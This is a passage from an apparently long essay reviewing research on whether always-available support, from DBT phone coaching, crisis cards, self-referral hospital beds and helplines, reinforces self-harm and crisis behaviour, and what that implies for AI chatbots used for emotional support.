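None of this work dealt with suicide attempts. The most relevant evidence on those comes from a 2006 trial by Linehan and others, which compared DBT with therapy from experts in the community. According to a summary by Behavioral Tech (2023), a DBT training organisation, 23% of the women in DBT attempted suicide, compared with 46% of the others. Women in DBT also visited emergency departments less often for psychiatric reasons.

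Coyle (2016), in *Relationships between Dialectical Behavior Therapy, psychiatric emergency room visits, and suicide attempts*, examined whether emergency visits were linked to later suicide attempts in a trial of 101 women with borderline personality disorder. During the year of treatment, women in DBT averaged 0.77 emergency visits, and those in the comparison group averaged 1.88. Each additional visit was associated with 38% more suicide attempts in the following year, after Coyle adjusted for attempts during treatment and earlier emergency visits.

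Coyle then tested whether DBT still made a difference once the analysis included these visits, having predicted that it would. The comparison group had about twice as many attempts as the DBT group in the follow-up year (a ratio of 1.99). When the analysis included the visits and earlier attempts, the ratio fell to 1.13, which was indistinguishable from no difference.

The thesis's estimate is too imprecise to show whether DBT works by keeping people out of emergency departments. Its standard error implies a plausible range for the second ratio of roughly 0.5 to 2.4, which includes the original 1.99, so the visits might explain all of DBT's advantage or hardly any of it. The published version, *On the potential for iatrogenic effects of psychiatric crisis services* (Coyle, Shaver and Linehan, 2018), is more cautious and concludes that DBT led to fewer attempts "in part" because it led to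 fewer visits.

The simplest explanation for the link between visits and attempts is severity, since the most suicidal women would go to hospital more and attempt suicide more. Coyle doubts this because women's suicide attempts, self-injury and suicidal thoughts before the trial did not predict how many visits they made during it. This argument is reasonable but not strong, because earlier emergency visits did predict later ones, and in the 2018 version earlier hospital admissions did too. Also, a test taken before treatment would not identify a woman whose life got much worse in the third month.

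Emergency care could also do harm by being unpleasant. Coyle cites research in which patients described psychiatric hospital care as frightening and demoralising, and felt abandoned. Someone who asks for help in a crisis and is treated as a nuisance may leave feeling less hopeful than when she arrived.

With reinforcement, the visits would instead do harm by giving the women something they needed. Linehan suggested in her manual that the temporary stability of a hospital may unintentionally reinforce suicidal behaviour in people whose lives are chaotic. Kinder staff would help if the trouble is demoralising care, but could make things worse if it is reinforcement, unless patients could get the same kindness without a crisis. Coyle had counts of visits but no record of what happened during them, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

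Coyle also raises the possibility that the visits are a marker of weaker coping skills. A woman who has learned to get through a crisis with her own skills has less need of an emergency department, and those skills may be what prevents later attempts. Or going to hospital may replace solving the problem herself, so she gets less practice. Chapman's client who came to rely on phone calls seems to have had a milder version of this problem.

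The study included about 100 women and recorded few attempts, so a handful of very unwell women who often used emergency departments could also account for much of the association. The highest number of visits by any one woman was four in the DBT group and 13 in the comparison group.

### Does this blame the patient?

Talk of reinforcement will sound to many patients like the old accusation that people self-harm to get attention. Turner notes that early theories treated self-injury as a form of communication, and that Linehan's manual and other works raised the concern that these theories could lead people to see self-injury as manipulative or not take it seriously.

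But reinforcement doesn't require intent, and Turner warns against reading the diary findings as evidence of deliberate manipulation. Suppose a woman hurts herself, and her partner finds out and comes home early for the rest of the week. She didn't plan this, and she may be ashamed and wish her partner had never known. If she is then more likely to hurt herself the next time she is alone and desperate, her partner's early return may have reinforced the self-harm, even though neither of them did anything wrong.

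This reply makes the theory harder to refute. If people can be unaware of what reinforces their behaviour, a patient who says "that isn't why I do it" hasn't disproved it, and a clinician who is already convinced can go on believing it whatever the patient says. Iwata's therapists could have learned from their counts that they were wrong about attention, but a nurse on a busy ward has no such counts. One of the themes that Lawson and Farquharson drew from their interviews with DBT staff was "It's not me, it's the client", and both staff and clients described pathologisation as a harm of the treatment. Clinicians should therefore treat reinforcement as a guess about one person, and say in advance what would make them give it up.

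People who believe that attention reinforces self-harm often conclude that they should be colder after it happens, but the same belief is equally a reason to respond sooner. Turner mentions a theory that self-injury can bring care when other signals of distress have failed. In *The Functions of Nonsuicidal Self-injury*, Dhingra describes people in prison who may self-injure because they have few other ways to affect what happens around them. If that is right, the obvious remedy is to respond when people first ask politely.

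### From patients to people who use AI

Reinforcement can't strengthen a behaviour that has never occurred, so this part of the worry concerns the minority of people using AI for emotional support who have already harmed themselves. Störkel puts the share of people who ever self-injure without suicidal intent at about 5% of the general population, though some studies of adolescents find rates as high as 17%. According to some of the newer theories Störkel describes, reinforcement explains why people continue to self-injure better than it explains why they start.

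For that minority, a chatbot can provide only some of the reinforcers in Nock and Prinstein's model. It can offer comfort and attention. It can't call off an argument or excuse anyone from work, although it can draft an email asking for time off. Relief that comes from self-injury itself doesn't depend on a chatbot. People seldom give comfort or attention as the reason for a particular act, and a chatbot's comfort may matter less to them than a partner's. In Turner's diary study, a partner knew about nearly all of the acts that anyone else knew about.

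The secrecy of self-injury is a reason for more concern. In the diaries, nobody else knew about most acts, so nobody could respond to them. Many people find a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, and some may tell it about acts they would otherwise keep secret. They would then get an immediate, sympathetic reply where they would otherwise have had none. That reply might persuade someone to get a wound looked at or to tell a friend. It might also reinforce the self-injury, particularly if the chatbot is warmer then than at other times. It is not known which effect is more common.

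Coyle's findings are harder to apply to chatbots. A chat at two in the morning involves neither the fright of an emergency department nor the stability of a ward, so a chatbot would have to demoralise people or reinforce their behaviour in some other way. The idea that people lose practice at handling their own problems applies more easily, because handing a problem to a chatbot is even easier than handing it to a hospital.

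Crisis behaviour also includes urgent expressions of suicidal distress, which are probably the easiest for a chatbot to reinforce. Self-injury is painful and most people have a strong aversion to it, but typing a more desperate sentence takes no extra effort. Colin has never harmed himself, but if the chatbot is tender only when he writes "I can't stand this", he could come to write it on nights when "I'm a bit low" would have been accurate. He wouldn't have to be lying or even notice the change. None of the studies above counted messages like these.

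## Could unlimited access weaken the link between crisis and attention?

If the chatbot responds to Colin as kindly on ordinary evenings as on terrible ones, he doesn't need a crisis to get kindness. Unlimited access could then weaken the link between crisis and attention, while a friend who has time only for emergencies strengthens it. The therapist who arranged calls every Monday and Friday, whatever had happened, relied on the same idea, as do suicide prevention services that keep in touch with people however they are doing.

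### Putting a number on the contingency

The usual measure of contingency is a subtraction called ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(attention given a crisis) − P(attention given no crisis)

*Time Allocation of Responding or Not-Responding in a Contingency Degradation Procedure* (Alcalá, Márquez and colleagues, 2023) traces ΔP, this measure of the contingency between an action and its consequence, to a 1965 paper by Jenkins and Ward. ΔP is 1 if attention follows every crisis and never comes otherwise. Vollmer and colleagues (2001) point out that therapists arrange this contingency for self-injury in the attention condition of a functional analysis. ΔP is 0 if a crisis makes no difference to attention, and negative if a crisis makes attention less likely. The 24-hour rule makes ΔP negative for phone calls to the therapist.

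Suppose we score each of Colin's evenings by whether someone, or something, gave him long and warm attention. With invented figures, three sources might compare like this:

| Source of attention | Given a crisis | Given no crisis | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy friend | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| An AI that is equally warm to everything | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| An AI whose replies become longer and warmer in a crisis | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

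The friend has little time but drops everything in an emergency, so a crisis makes a large difference to how much attention Colin gets. A crisis makes no difference with the equally warm AI. The AI in the last row also answers every message within seconds, but on ordinary evenings it mostly sends a couple of brisk sentences, so its ΔP is nearly as high as the friend's. It may also strengthen crisis messages more than the friend does, since the friend would tire after the third crisis in a week.

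Constant availability therefore doesn't determine whether attention depends on crisis. If any reply counted as attention, both AIs would score 0, because both always reply. What matters is when Colin gets the replies he values. Whether real systems answer distress more warmly would have to be checked for each product.

Even if ΔP for crises is 0, ΔP for turning to the AI is still close to 1, because Colin gets a reply only if he writes. The AI also can't change what other people do. If Colin wants his friend's concern, the friend's 0.70 still applies, and kind replies from a chatbot may be a poor substitute.

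### Do people respond to free rewards?

The argument assumes that people are sensitive to ΔP, not only to something pleasant following what they did. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) tested this in 27 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 27 without it. In each second of a two-minute block, participants could press the space bar or not, and either choice could bring a 25p reward.

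When pressing was rewarded 60% of the time and waiting never was, people without OCD pressed in 62% of the seconds. The researchers then added free rewards without changing the rate for pressing. Pressing fell to 38% when waiting was rewarded 30% of the time, and to 29% when waiting was rewarded as often as pressing. In similar blocks with no rewards, people still pressed in 38% of the seconds, so free rewards seem to have reduced pressing at least as much as removing every reward did. That is encouraging if the aim is to weaken crisis behaviour without refusing to answer anyone. But pressing didn't stop, perhaps because, like typing a more desperate message, it carried no penalty.

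People with OCD adjusted less. When waiting led to a reward half as often as pressing, they pressed in 53% of the seconds, compared with 38% for the others. They were just as good at judging how much difference pressing made. So some people may keep doing something they know makes little difference, and telling them the AI is always there might not be enough to change that.

A long history of getting help only in emergencies could also make the habit hard to shift. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained 50 students over three days to press keys for points, with four times as much practice on one key as on another. They then made waiting earn more points than pressing. Presses on the more practised key fell from about 0.9 a second to 0.4, and presses on the other key fell by about as much, so there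 was no clear sign that extra practice made pressing harder to stop. However, individuals varied widely, and three days of pressing keys is a weak test of what happens to someone who has learned since childhood that help comes only in an emergency.

Rats show the same pattern. Alcalá and colleagues trained ten rats to press a lever for water, then also gave them water for not pressing. The rats pressed less, and they divided their time between pressing and not pressing roughly in proportion to the water each had brought. Free rewards may therefore reduce a behaviour partly by making it worthwhile to do something else.

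### Experiments with free attention

For decades, clinicians have treated self-injury with freely given attention, a method called noncontingent reinforcement. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes a 1993 experiment by Timothy Vollmer and colleagues with three women with developmental disabilities whose self-injury was reinforced by attention. The therapists gave each woman attention at fixed times, whatever she was doing, and gave none in response to self-injury. All three women injured themselves less.

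Later research mostly agrees. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* describes an experiment that alternated the two arrangements. Self-injury increased when it brought attention and fell almost to zero when attention was free. A meta-analysis by Richman and others, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite, pooled single-case experiments on noncontingent reinforcement and found that it reduced problem behaviour by an average of 1.58 standard deviations. That is a very large effect, although single-case experiments usually find larger effects than trials that compare groups. In a series of 27 treatments by Phillips and others, free reinforcers generally worked when other people's responses maintained the behaviour. When the behaviour produced its own reinforcer, the therapists often had to add something else.

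Free attention could reduce self-injury through satiation, where a person who has had plenty of attention wants less of it for a while, or through extinction, where self-injury declines because it no longer brings anything. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by stopping the free attention. If the behaviour returns at once, satiation was probably holding it down, and if it stays low, the person has probably learned that self-injury no longer works. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that some people showed one pattern and some the other. For someone like Colin, satiation would help only while he had the app, but the effect of extinction might last after he stopped using it.

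Neither explanation covers all the results. Lomas and others worked with three boys whose difficult behaviour got them out of tasks. The boys kept getting a 20-second break whenever they misbehaved, but every 15 seconds a therapist also gave them a favourite food and a few words of praise. Misbehaviour fell and cooperation rose, even though misbehaving still earned a break and the boys hadn't had enough breaks to stop wanting them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez suggest that the free food and praise prompted other activities that left less room for misbehaviour. If so, a chatbot's company might reduce crisis behaviour a little even in someone who wants a friend's attention instead, but nobody seems to have tested that.

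A chatbot could not safely copy Vollmer's whole procedure, because ignoring someone who has just harmed themselves is dangerous. The more relevant experiment, *An evaluation of contingency strength and response suppression* (Borrero, Vollmer and Wright, 2002), involved two people with developmental disabilities who were often aggressive. The researchers made reinforcement equally likely whether or not aggression had occurred, so ΔP, as used in the table, was 0 even though the reinforcer still sometimes followed aggression. Aggression fell to low levels in both people. An AI that responds kindly in a crisis and just as kindly at other times would resemble this arrangement. Two people's aggression is a narrow basis for predicting what suicidal adults will do, but the result shows that reducing a behaviour doesn't always require withholding a response to it.

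### What can go wrong

Behaviour analysts have long worried that attention given regardless of behaviour will sometimes arrive just after the problem behaviour and reinforce it by accident. The worry goes back to B. F. Skinner, who reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at fixed times developed their own rituals, such as turning anticlockwise, as though the ritual had produced the food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez quote the behaviour analyst Holden, who remembered a colleague at a 1997 conference dismissing noncontingent reinforcement as unrealistic, probably because of this worry.

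The fear of accidental reinforcement has turned out to be mostly unfounded. Researchers who recorded pigeons' movements more carefully found that the birds tended to behave alike, in ways that looked like ordinary searching for food. In one experiment with people, only three of 20 students developed a consistent superstition about levers that had no effect. In treatment, accidental reinforcement seems to be rare and brief, but some therapists still guard against it. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment*, which covers autistic children who run away from carers, describes therapists who delayed free toys and other items by five seconds if a child had just run off.

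A chatbot can't avoid the pairing in this way, because it answers every desperate message within seconds. That alone may not matter, since Borrero's result suggests that a reinforcer can follow a behaviour without increasing it, provided people get the reinforcer as often at other times. But if the AI is even somewhat more tender in a crisis, that condition isn't met, and the tenderness comes immediately after the words that produced it, which is ideal timing for learning.

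Human carers also have limited time. A therapist might start by giving attention every few seconds, then has to lengthen the gaps until a family could keep up the schedule, and the problem behaviour sometimes returns as the gaps grow. Wallace and colleagues (2012), in *Noncontingent reinforcement*, compared two ways of lengthening the gaps with three people. The results favoured continuing to withhold the reinforcer after the problem behaviour, which was otherwise liable to return. An AI can't withhold its replies to suicidal people, so it would probably have to keep giving plenty of ordinary attention, which it could do indefinitely, unlike a therapist.

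Its owner might not want to pay for that, though. If a company capped ordinary chats but exempted emergencies, a crisis would again bring attention that Colin couldn't get otherwise. Free reinforcers may also make a behaviour harder to extinguish later. In an experiment with three people, two kept up their problem behaviour longer during extinction when earlier sessions had included extra free reinforcers. Someone used to constant attention might therefore cope worse with a sudden loss of access than the treatment results suggest.

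Free attention also teaches no new skill and may get in the way of learning one. Goh and colleagues (2000), in *Competition between noncontingent and contingent reinforcement schedules during response acquisition*, gave people frequent free reinforcers while trying to teach them to ask for what they wanted. Self-injury stopped, but the people hardly ever asked, presumably because they already had what asking would have brought. Similarly, if the AI comforts Colin before he has to tell anyone he is struggling, he may have fewer crises and still be no better at ringing his friend. Lengthening the gaps between free attention gives a therapist a chance to teach asking, so an AI that never becomes less available might lose that chance.

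People may not want an AI that is equally warm whatever they tell it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that people tend to prefer reinforcement that depends on what they do, probably because it then comes when they want it. If Colin wrote that his mother had died and got the reply he usually gets about his tomatoes, he would feel that nobody was listening. Making ordinary replies warmer seems better than making crisis replies cooler. That would lower ΔP, but probably not to 0, since a good reply to grief has to differ from a good reply about tomatoes.

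### The argument from attachment

Attachment theory, which explains how people bond with those who protect and comfort them, offers a different reason to think that reliable support reduces distress. In this theory, a baby cries to bring a caregiver close and stops once the caregiver comes. A baby who can count on this has less reason to cry. In *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?*, Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn contrast this with the operant view, which predicts that a prompt response will reinforce crying.

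The evidence that made the attachment view famous came from *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness* (Bell and Ainsworth, 1972), a study of 26 mothers and babies in Baltimore through the babies' first year. Babies whose mothers responded promptly and consistently came to cry less often and for less time. Picking the baby up was the best way to end a bout of crying, but later crying was more closely related to how promptly the mother responded than to how well she calmed the baby. If that carried over to adults, it would favour AI support, which is always prompt even when it isn't especially soothing.

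Behaviourists could fairly object that nobody had assigned mothers to respond quickly or slowly. A calm baby may be easier to respond to, and mother and baby may share a temperament. Behaviourists can also explain the finding through reinforcement. A mother who comes at the first whimper reinforces whimpering, while one who comes only after ten minutes reinforces ten minutes of crying. The quick mother may also give her baby plenty of attention when it isn't crying, which would lower ΔP. On either account, it helps to respond early, as DBT therapists try to do.

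Replication didn't clearly support the Baltimore result. *Maternal Unresponsiveness and Infant Crying* (1987), by Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn, describes home visits every three weeks to 25 mothers and babies during the first nine months. Unexpectedly, the more often mothers ignored bouts of crying in the first nine weeks, the less often their babies cried in the next nine, even after accounting for how much the babies had cried at first. Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn suggested that "benign neglect" of mild fussing might help babies learn to cope with it. The finding suggests that answering every small complaint at once may not be ideal, which is a problem for a product that does so, but it doesn't mean that ignoring serious distress is good for babies.

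Brooke Feeney, a psychologist, tested the attachment argument on adults in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007). Her two studies of couples used self-reports, laboratory observations and an experiment that varied how much help a partner gave. People whose partners accepted their dependence when they needed support, for example by responding sensitively to distress, tended to be less dependent and more self-sufficient. The causation could partly run the other way, since it is easier to be patient with a partner who rarely needs help. But the finding is evidence against the view that giving support on request must produce more requests.

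The attachment argument also differs from the ΔP argument, and the two can support opposite designs. An AI with a ΔP of 0 gives a user the same attention on a bad night as on any other. Feeney's supportive partners noticed distress and responded to it, so their attention may well have had a positive ΔP. If attachment theory is right about adults, getting attention when distressed can make someone more secure, and a cooler or more uniform AI would lose that benefit. Finding out which argument is right for a particular user would require tracking that user's crises over time.

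It is hard to know how much of this applies to chatbots. Adults can learn a breathing exercise or ring a friend, which babies can't do, and a chatbot can't offer physical comfort. Feeney's couples also shared their daily lives, and a partner who comforts someone in the evening may encourage them to apply for a job the next morning. That encouragement could be part of why they became more independent. A chatbot can send similar words, but it won't be there in person to ask whether they applied.

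### What free attention leaves in place

Even free attention wouldn't remove negative reinforcement, such as Colin's relief from dread. Iwata, in *Negative Reinforcement in Applied Behavior Analysis*, treats this as a separate problem with its own treatments, one of which resembles free attention. If a child hits people to get out of lessons, a therapist can give regular breaks whether or not the child hits anyone. This works because the therapist controls the lessons. Colin's dread isn't under anyone's control in that way, so nobody can schedule regular breaks from it.

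Suppose Colin's dread lifts within ten minutes on 70% of the occasions when he writes to the AI, and on 20% of the occasions when he feels the same dread but doesn't write. For relief, ΔP is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Making the AI kinder on ordinary evenings would not change that figure. Kindness might still help indirectly by making Colin less lonely, and so less often full of dread, and the results for the boys in Lomas's study show that free rewards can sometimes compete with an escape that still works. But when the dread comes, writing to the AI would still be the fastest way to end it.

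## Does immediate access to human help reduce crises?

For decades, doctors and charities have offered suicidal people immediate access to another person, and in a few cases researchers assigned that access at random. If being able to reach someone at any hour reinforces crises, people with that access should have more of them. Mostly they have had about as many as people without it, though one result leans towards more crises.

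### A card with a phone number

The experiments closest to an always-available chatbot gave patients a green card they could use to get help. In *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm* (1993), Morgan and Jones offered people who had harmed themselves for the first time quick and easy access to an on-call trainee psychiatrist. Over the next year, these patients had significantly fewer incidents of actual or seriously threatened self-harm than a comparison group, and made far fewer demands on medical and psychiatric services.

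The reinforcement account predicts the opposite, especially as the count included threats. If being able to phone a doctor rewarded desperate messages, people with the card should have sent more of them. But these patients had only just begun to self-harm, so there was little habit for attention to maintain.

In *Crisis telephone consultation for deliberate self-harm patients* (1999), Evans, Morgan and colleagues tested the card with a broader group of 827 people in hospital after self-harm, nearly half of whom had harmed themselves before. They randomly chose 417 to receive the card, which offered phone consultations with an on-call psychiatrist at any hour for six months. The other 410 received only usual care, which ranged from advice to psychiatric admission.

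After six months, the card had made no significant difference to repeat self-harm overall. The odds ratio was 1.20, where a figure above 1 means more repetition among people with the card. People who had harmed themselves for the first time seemed to benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.64, while those with a history of self-harm seemed to do worse. The researchers called any conclusion about these subgroups speculative and followed the patients for another six months. The table shows how many had returned to hospital after self-harm within a year.

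| | With the card | Without the card | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-time self-harm** | 30 (13.6%) | 31 (15.0%) | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.52) |
| **Earlier self-harm** | 60 (30.9%) | 45 (22.5%) | 1.54 (0.98 to 2.42) |
| **All patients** | 90 (21.6%) | 77 (18.8%) | 1.19 (0.85 to 1.67) |

The middle row shows the troubling result. After the six-month results, Darely offered a reinforcement explanation in a letter to the journal under the same title (2000). Darely argued that people who repeatedly harm themselves may use self-harm to communicate, so paying more attention to it through the card may have made it worse.

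This may be right, but chance could also explain the result. A test of whether the card worked differently in the two subgroups gave a p-value of 0.12, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in eight even if the card had the same effect on everyone. The apparent benefit to first-timers had also mostly disappeared by 12 months, as chance findings tend to do.

The low use of the card also weakens the reinforcement explanation. Only 70 of the 417 phoned during the six months, most of them once. Among people with earlier self-harm, about 16 more repeated it than expected from the rate without the card. If the calls caused this, they must have led nearly a quarter of all callers to harm themselves again, in most cases after a single conversation. Darely's version doesn't require any calls, since the card itself might count as attention. But patients got the card once, and it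 gave them a way to reach a doctor without harming themselves again. In that respect, it resembled phone coaching in DBT.

People who phoned were far more likely to repeat self-harm than cardholders who didn't (odds ratio 4.91). The simplest explanation, as with emergency visits and later suicide attempts, is that the people who sought help were in more severe distress to begin with. The researchers also wondered whether the calls had left some people feeling rejected. Darely had similar doubts about how available the trainees were and how much they knew about counselling by phone. If the conversations were the problem, the remedy is to improve them, and the same may be true of chatbots that people turn to in acute distress.

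Even so, I wouldn't dismiss the middle row.

For people who had self-harmed before, the card's plausible effect ranges from almost none to more than doubling the odds of repetition, so it is unlikely to have helped them and may have harmed them. The worry about AI support is also most serious for this group.

*Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, describes another trial with the opposite pattern, in which adolescents left hospital with a green card that let them return on demand. Within a year, 6% attempted suicide again, compared with 12% of those without a card. The difference was not significant, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Small trials of this kind are seldom conclusive, because most people don't repeat self-harm within a year. In *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, Owens, Horrocks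 and House report a median one-year rate of 16% for non-fatal repetition.

### Hospital beds on request

People with a crisis card are still expected to be in crisis before they ring. Getting a psychiatric bed is usually harder, because patients have to persuade a doctor that they need one. Patients who harm themselves on the ward also tend to stay longer. If a hospital stay is reinforcing, it therefore rewards patients for being, or seeming, very unwell.

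Clinics in southern Sweden tried a different approach, called brief admission by self-referral. Patients sign a contract in advance and decide when to come in, for up to three nights at a time and up to three times a month. Staff are supposed to be warm and to praise patients for coming. Patients bring their own medication, can have one or two conversations a day with ward staff, and don't see the ward doctor. If patients harm themselves during a stay, that stay ends after a discussion of what went wrong, but they can come back another time.

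Under these rules, patients are still meant to come in when their risk is rising and their other efforts to stay safe are failing, according to Liljedahl, Helleman and colleagues (2017) in *A standardized crisis management model for self-harming and suicidal individuals*. However, they do not have to prove that this is the case.

In *Effect of Brief Admission to Hospital by Self-referral for Individuals Who Self-harm*, Westling, Daukantaitė and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 125 adults to usual care with or without the option of admitting themselves to hospital for a short stay. All self-harmed or were repeatedly suicidal, and had recently spent at least a week in hospital or made several emergency visits. Those who could admit themselves averaged 60 days in hospital in the six months before the trial and 30 in the second half of the trial year.

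People with usual care alone also improved, going from 52 days to 29, and the two groups did not differ significantly in hospital days, compulsory admissions or emergency visits. Researchers had recruited everyone after a very bad six months, so most were likely to improve anyway.

Self-injury fell in both groups too. It went from 6.8 acts a fortnight to 4.4 among people who could admit themselves, and from 5.4 to 4.4 among the others. The difference between these declines could be due to chance. Nobody in the self-admission group became steadily more suicidal or harmed themselves increasingly severely during the trial. Three participants died by suicide, but none had used self-admission.

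A warm welcome, with no need to prove a crisis, did not noticeably increase or reduce crises in people at high risk. However, a Danish study that Westling and colleagues cite matched patients who could admit themselves to hospital with similar patients who couldn't, and those who could used more hospital care. The patients mostly had schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the study was not randomised, but it is some evidence that easier access can lead to more use.

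The longer-term results are more encouraging. In *Brief Admission by Self‐Referral*, Daukantaitė, Lindkvist and colleagues (2025) followed 62 of the Swedish participants for four years after they gained access. On average, the participants used nearly eight days of self-referred admission in the first six months and fewer than four in the last six. Forty hardly used it at any point, 14 used it a lot at first and then less, and eight used it heavily throughout.

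Some participants described the intended effect of free access. One valued "not needing to convince someone of how sick you are". Another said knowing a bed was available helped them get through bad periods without using it. A third felt less need for care once it was easier to get, but also called the ward "mostly a place for storage".

Some people used the service less because they had recovered or started DBT, but others stayed away because earlier hospital stays had traumatised them or because they felt too unwell to organise the trip. Half of the original participants are also missing from the four-year results, including several who had died. One participant reported that emergency staff refused to help until they had used all three of their self-referred admissions for the month. An overstretched clinic might similarly turn Colin away because he already has an app.

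The eight heavy users had more trouble with everyday tasks than the others, and six of them said the admissions had helped a lot. They may have kept coming because they were more unwell, or easy access to a bed may have prevented them from learning to manage without one. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Hagsäter, Ohlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-initiated brief admission*, found the same uneven use among 38 patients at another Swedish hospital. Of the 34 with complete records for the first six months, five used more than half of the days, while 19 used three days or fewer. The hospital had set aside two rooms for these patients, who occupied them less than a fifth of the time. Ordinary voluntary admissions fell after patients signed up, but injuries that needed medical care did not. The study had no comparison group, so it gives little evidence about whether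 signing up caused the fall in admissions, but it shows that many of these patients rarely asked for help even though they could have it whenever they wanted.

### What crisis lines achieve

All nine studies of telephone crisis lines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, a 2026 scoping review, reported less suicidal distress after the call. But people ring when they feel terrible, and some would have felt better an hour later without ringing. The women in Störkel's diary study, for example, became less distressed even when they resisted an urge to self-injure.

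Callers who feel better after a call may still be in danger. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed young people whom staff at a Chinese hotline had judged to be at high risk. Researchers reached 1,656 of the 2,000 callers again, and 16.8% of those had engaged in a suicidal act within 12 months. The true figure may be higher, because the callers they couldn't reach were more likely to have reported strong suicidal intent. The study had no comparison group of similar people who never called, so it can't show whether the hotline made things better or worse.

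Controlled evidence on crisis lines is scarce, partly because it would be unethical to leave calls unanswered. Most lines are also anonymous, so researchers often can't find callers again. And suicide is rare enough, even among callers, that a trial would need a huge number of participants to detect a difference in deaths.

The best recent evidence therefore comes from a nationwide change. In July 2022, the United States replaced the ten-digit number of its national suicide prevention line with 988. A $1.5 billion campaign to expand crisis centres and their staff accompanied the change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026). Vishal Patel, of Harvard Medical School, and colleagues used earlier trends to estimate how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change.

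AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 youth suicide deaths by the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 forecast. Deaths were 18.2% below the forecast in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), and 10.6% below it in the ten with the lowest uptake.

Those state figures are evidence that the effect is real but smaller than the headline figure. If deaths fell by more than a tenth where relatively few extra people called, something else was probably reducing them too. Subtracting that fall from the fall in the busiest states gives a rough estimate of what the extra calls achieved there, about eight percentage points, assuming the states were otherwise alike.

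PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* describes two further checks. The reduction was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line, and there was no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. Patel's team acknowledges that 988 may not be the only cause, and suicide has fallen in the US overall.

Deaths did not rise after help became much easier to reach, which is the important finding for the worry about reinforcement. But if 988 had saved some people's lives while leading others to have more frequent crises, the study would have missed the extra crises because it counted only deaths. Most people would accept that trade-off, but it would still be worth knowing about.

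### People who ring almost every day

A crisis line is one of the few human services that someone can use as often as Colin might use a chatbot. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) analysed 411,725 calls made over 18 months to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline. 3% of callers made 60% of the calls, an average of about 95 each, compared with fewer than two for everyone else.

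Use of DBT phone coaching and the Swedish beds was similarly uneven, so an average can hide both the people who most need unlimited access and the people it might harm.

Frequent callers to Lifeline were more likely than other callers to be male or transgender, to have never married, and to have mental health problems or be suicidal. Researchers interviewed 19 of them, of whom 15 couldn't work and 13 lived alone. In *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention*, Mishara, Côté and Dargis conclude that frequent callers are at least as suicidal as other callers and generally don't ring about trivial things. But *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling* points out that the evidence on suicide risk is inconsistent, perhaps because researchers disagree about what counts as frequent. Some studies have included anyone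 who rang twice.

Pirkis and colleagues argue that helplines reinforce frequent calling by letting people remain anonymous and call as often as they like. Callers also mentioned positive reinforcement and unrestricted access in interviews. Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare different access rules, and 19 interviews can't show what would happen if Lifeline changed its rules.

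Their survey also suggests that Lifeline mostly reinforces calling rather than crises. Of 69 frequent callers, 86% said they regularly rang to tell Lifeline how they were feeling, and 59% had nobody else to talk to. Only 39% said they were in an immediate crisis.

Whether the calls maintain distress probably depends on the caller. The researchers identified three types from the interviews: "addicted" callers, who ring out of habit and can't resist the urge; "support-seeking" callers, who can't cope with constant stress; and "reactive" callers, who ring when something upsets them. The addicted callers sound like Chapman's client who rang too often. But someone who is ill, out of work and alone may ring every day because those problems persist. In that case, they would keep ringing as often even if each call helped.

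Helplines have tried limiting calls from frequent callers. Only three of the 19 studies that Middleton, Gunn and colleagues reviewed in *Systematic review of research into frequent callers to crisis helplines* tested an intervention. Pirkis and colleagues, who drew on that review, report that limiting calls or assigning each caller a particular helper showed promise in reducing the number or length of calls. The evidence that these measures made callers less suicidal was weaker.

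Limiting calls predictably reduces their number, but Mishara and colleagues complain that researchers have rarely checked whether the callers' symptoms or problems improved. Many frequent callers already use other services and find that those don't meet their needs, though helplines often assume these callers would be better off elsewhere.

Planned calls may be a kinder alternative. Pirkis and colleagues propose that a frequent caller agree regular call times with a specially trained helper, perhaps daily at first, then weekly, then monthly. The caller could still ring the ordinary line in an emergency. These calls resemble the scheduled calls in the DBT case report, except that they would gradually become less frequent. The researchers recommended a randomised trial, partly because they feared people might use the new service as well as the old one.

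Mishara and colleagues describe a similar Australian programme, in which trained helpers made 12 calls to each person. Participants were satisfied and some improved, but only 45% stayed to the end, and there was no comparison group.

Much of the case for limiting frequent callers rests on protecting other callers and helpline staff. Lifeline answered 83% of its 884,000 crisis calls in 2014, and frequent callers made it harder for others to get through. Helpers also find these calls frustrating, and some burn out. A chatbot can talk to many people at once and doesn't burn out, so a company that limited use would need to show that the limit helped the user. There is very little evidence from helplines on whether limits help the caller.

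### When the service gets in touch first

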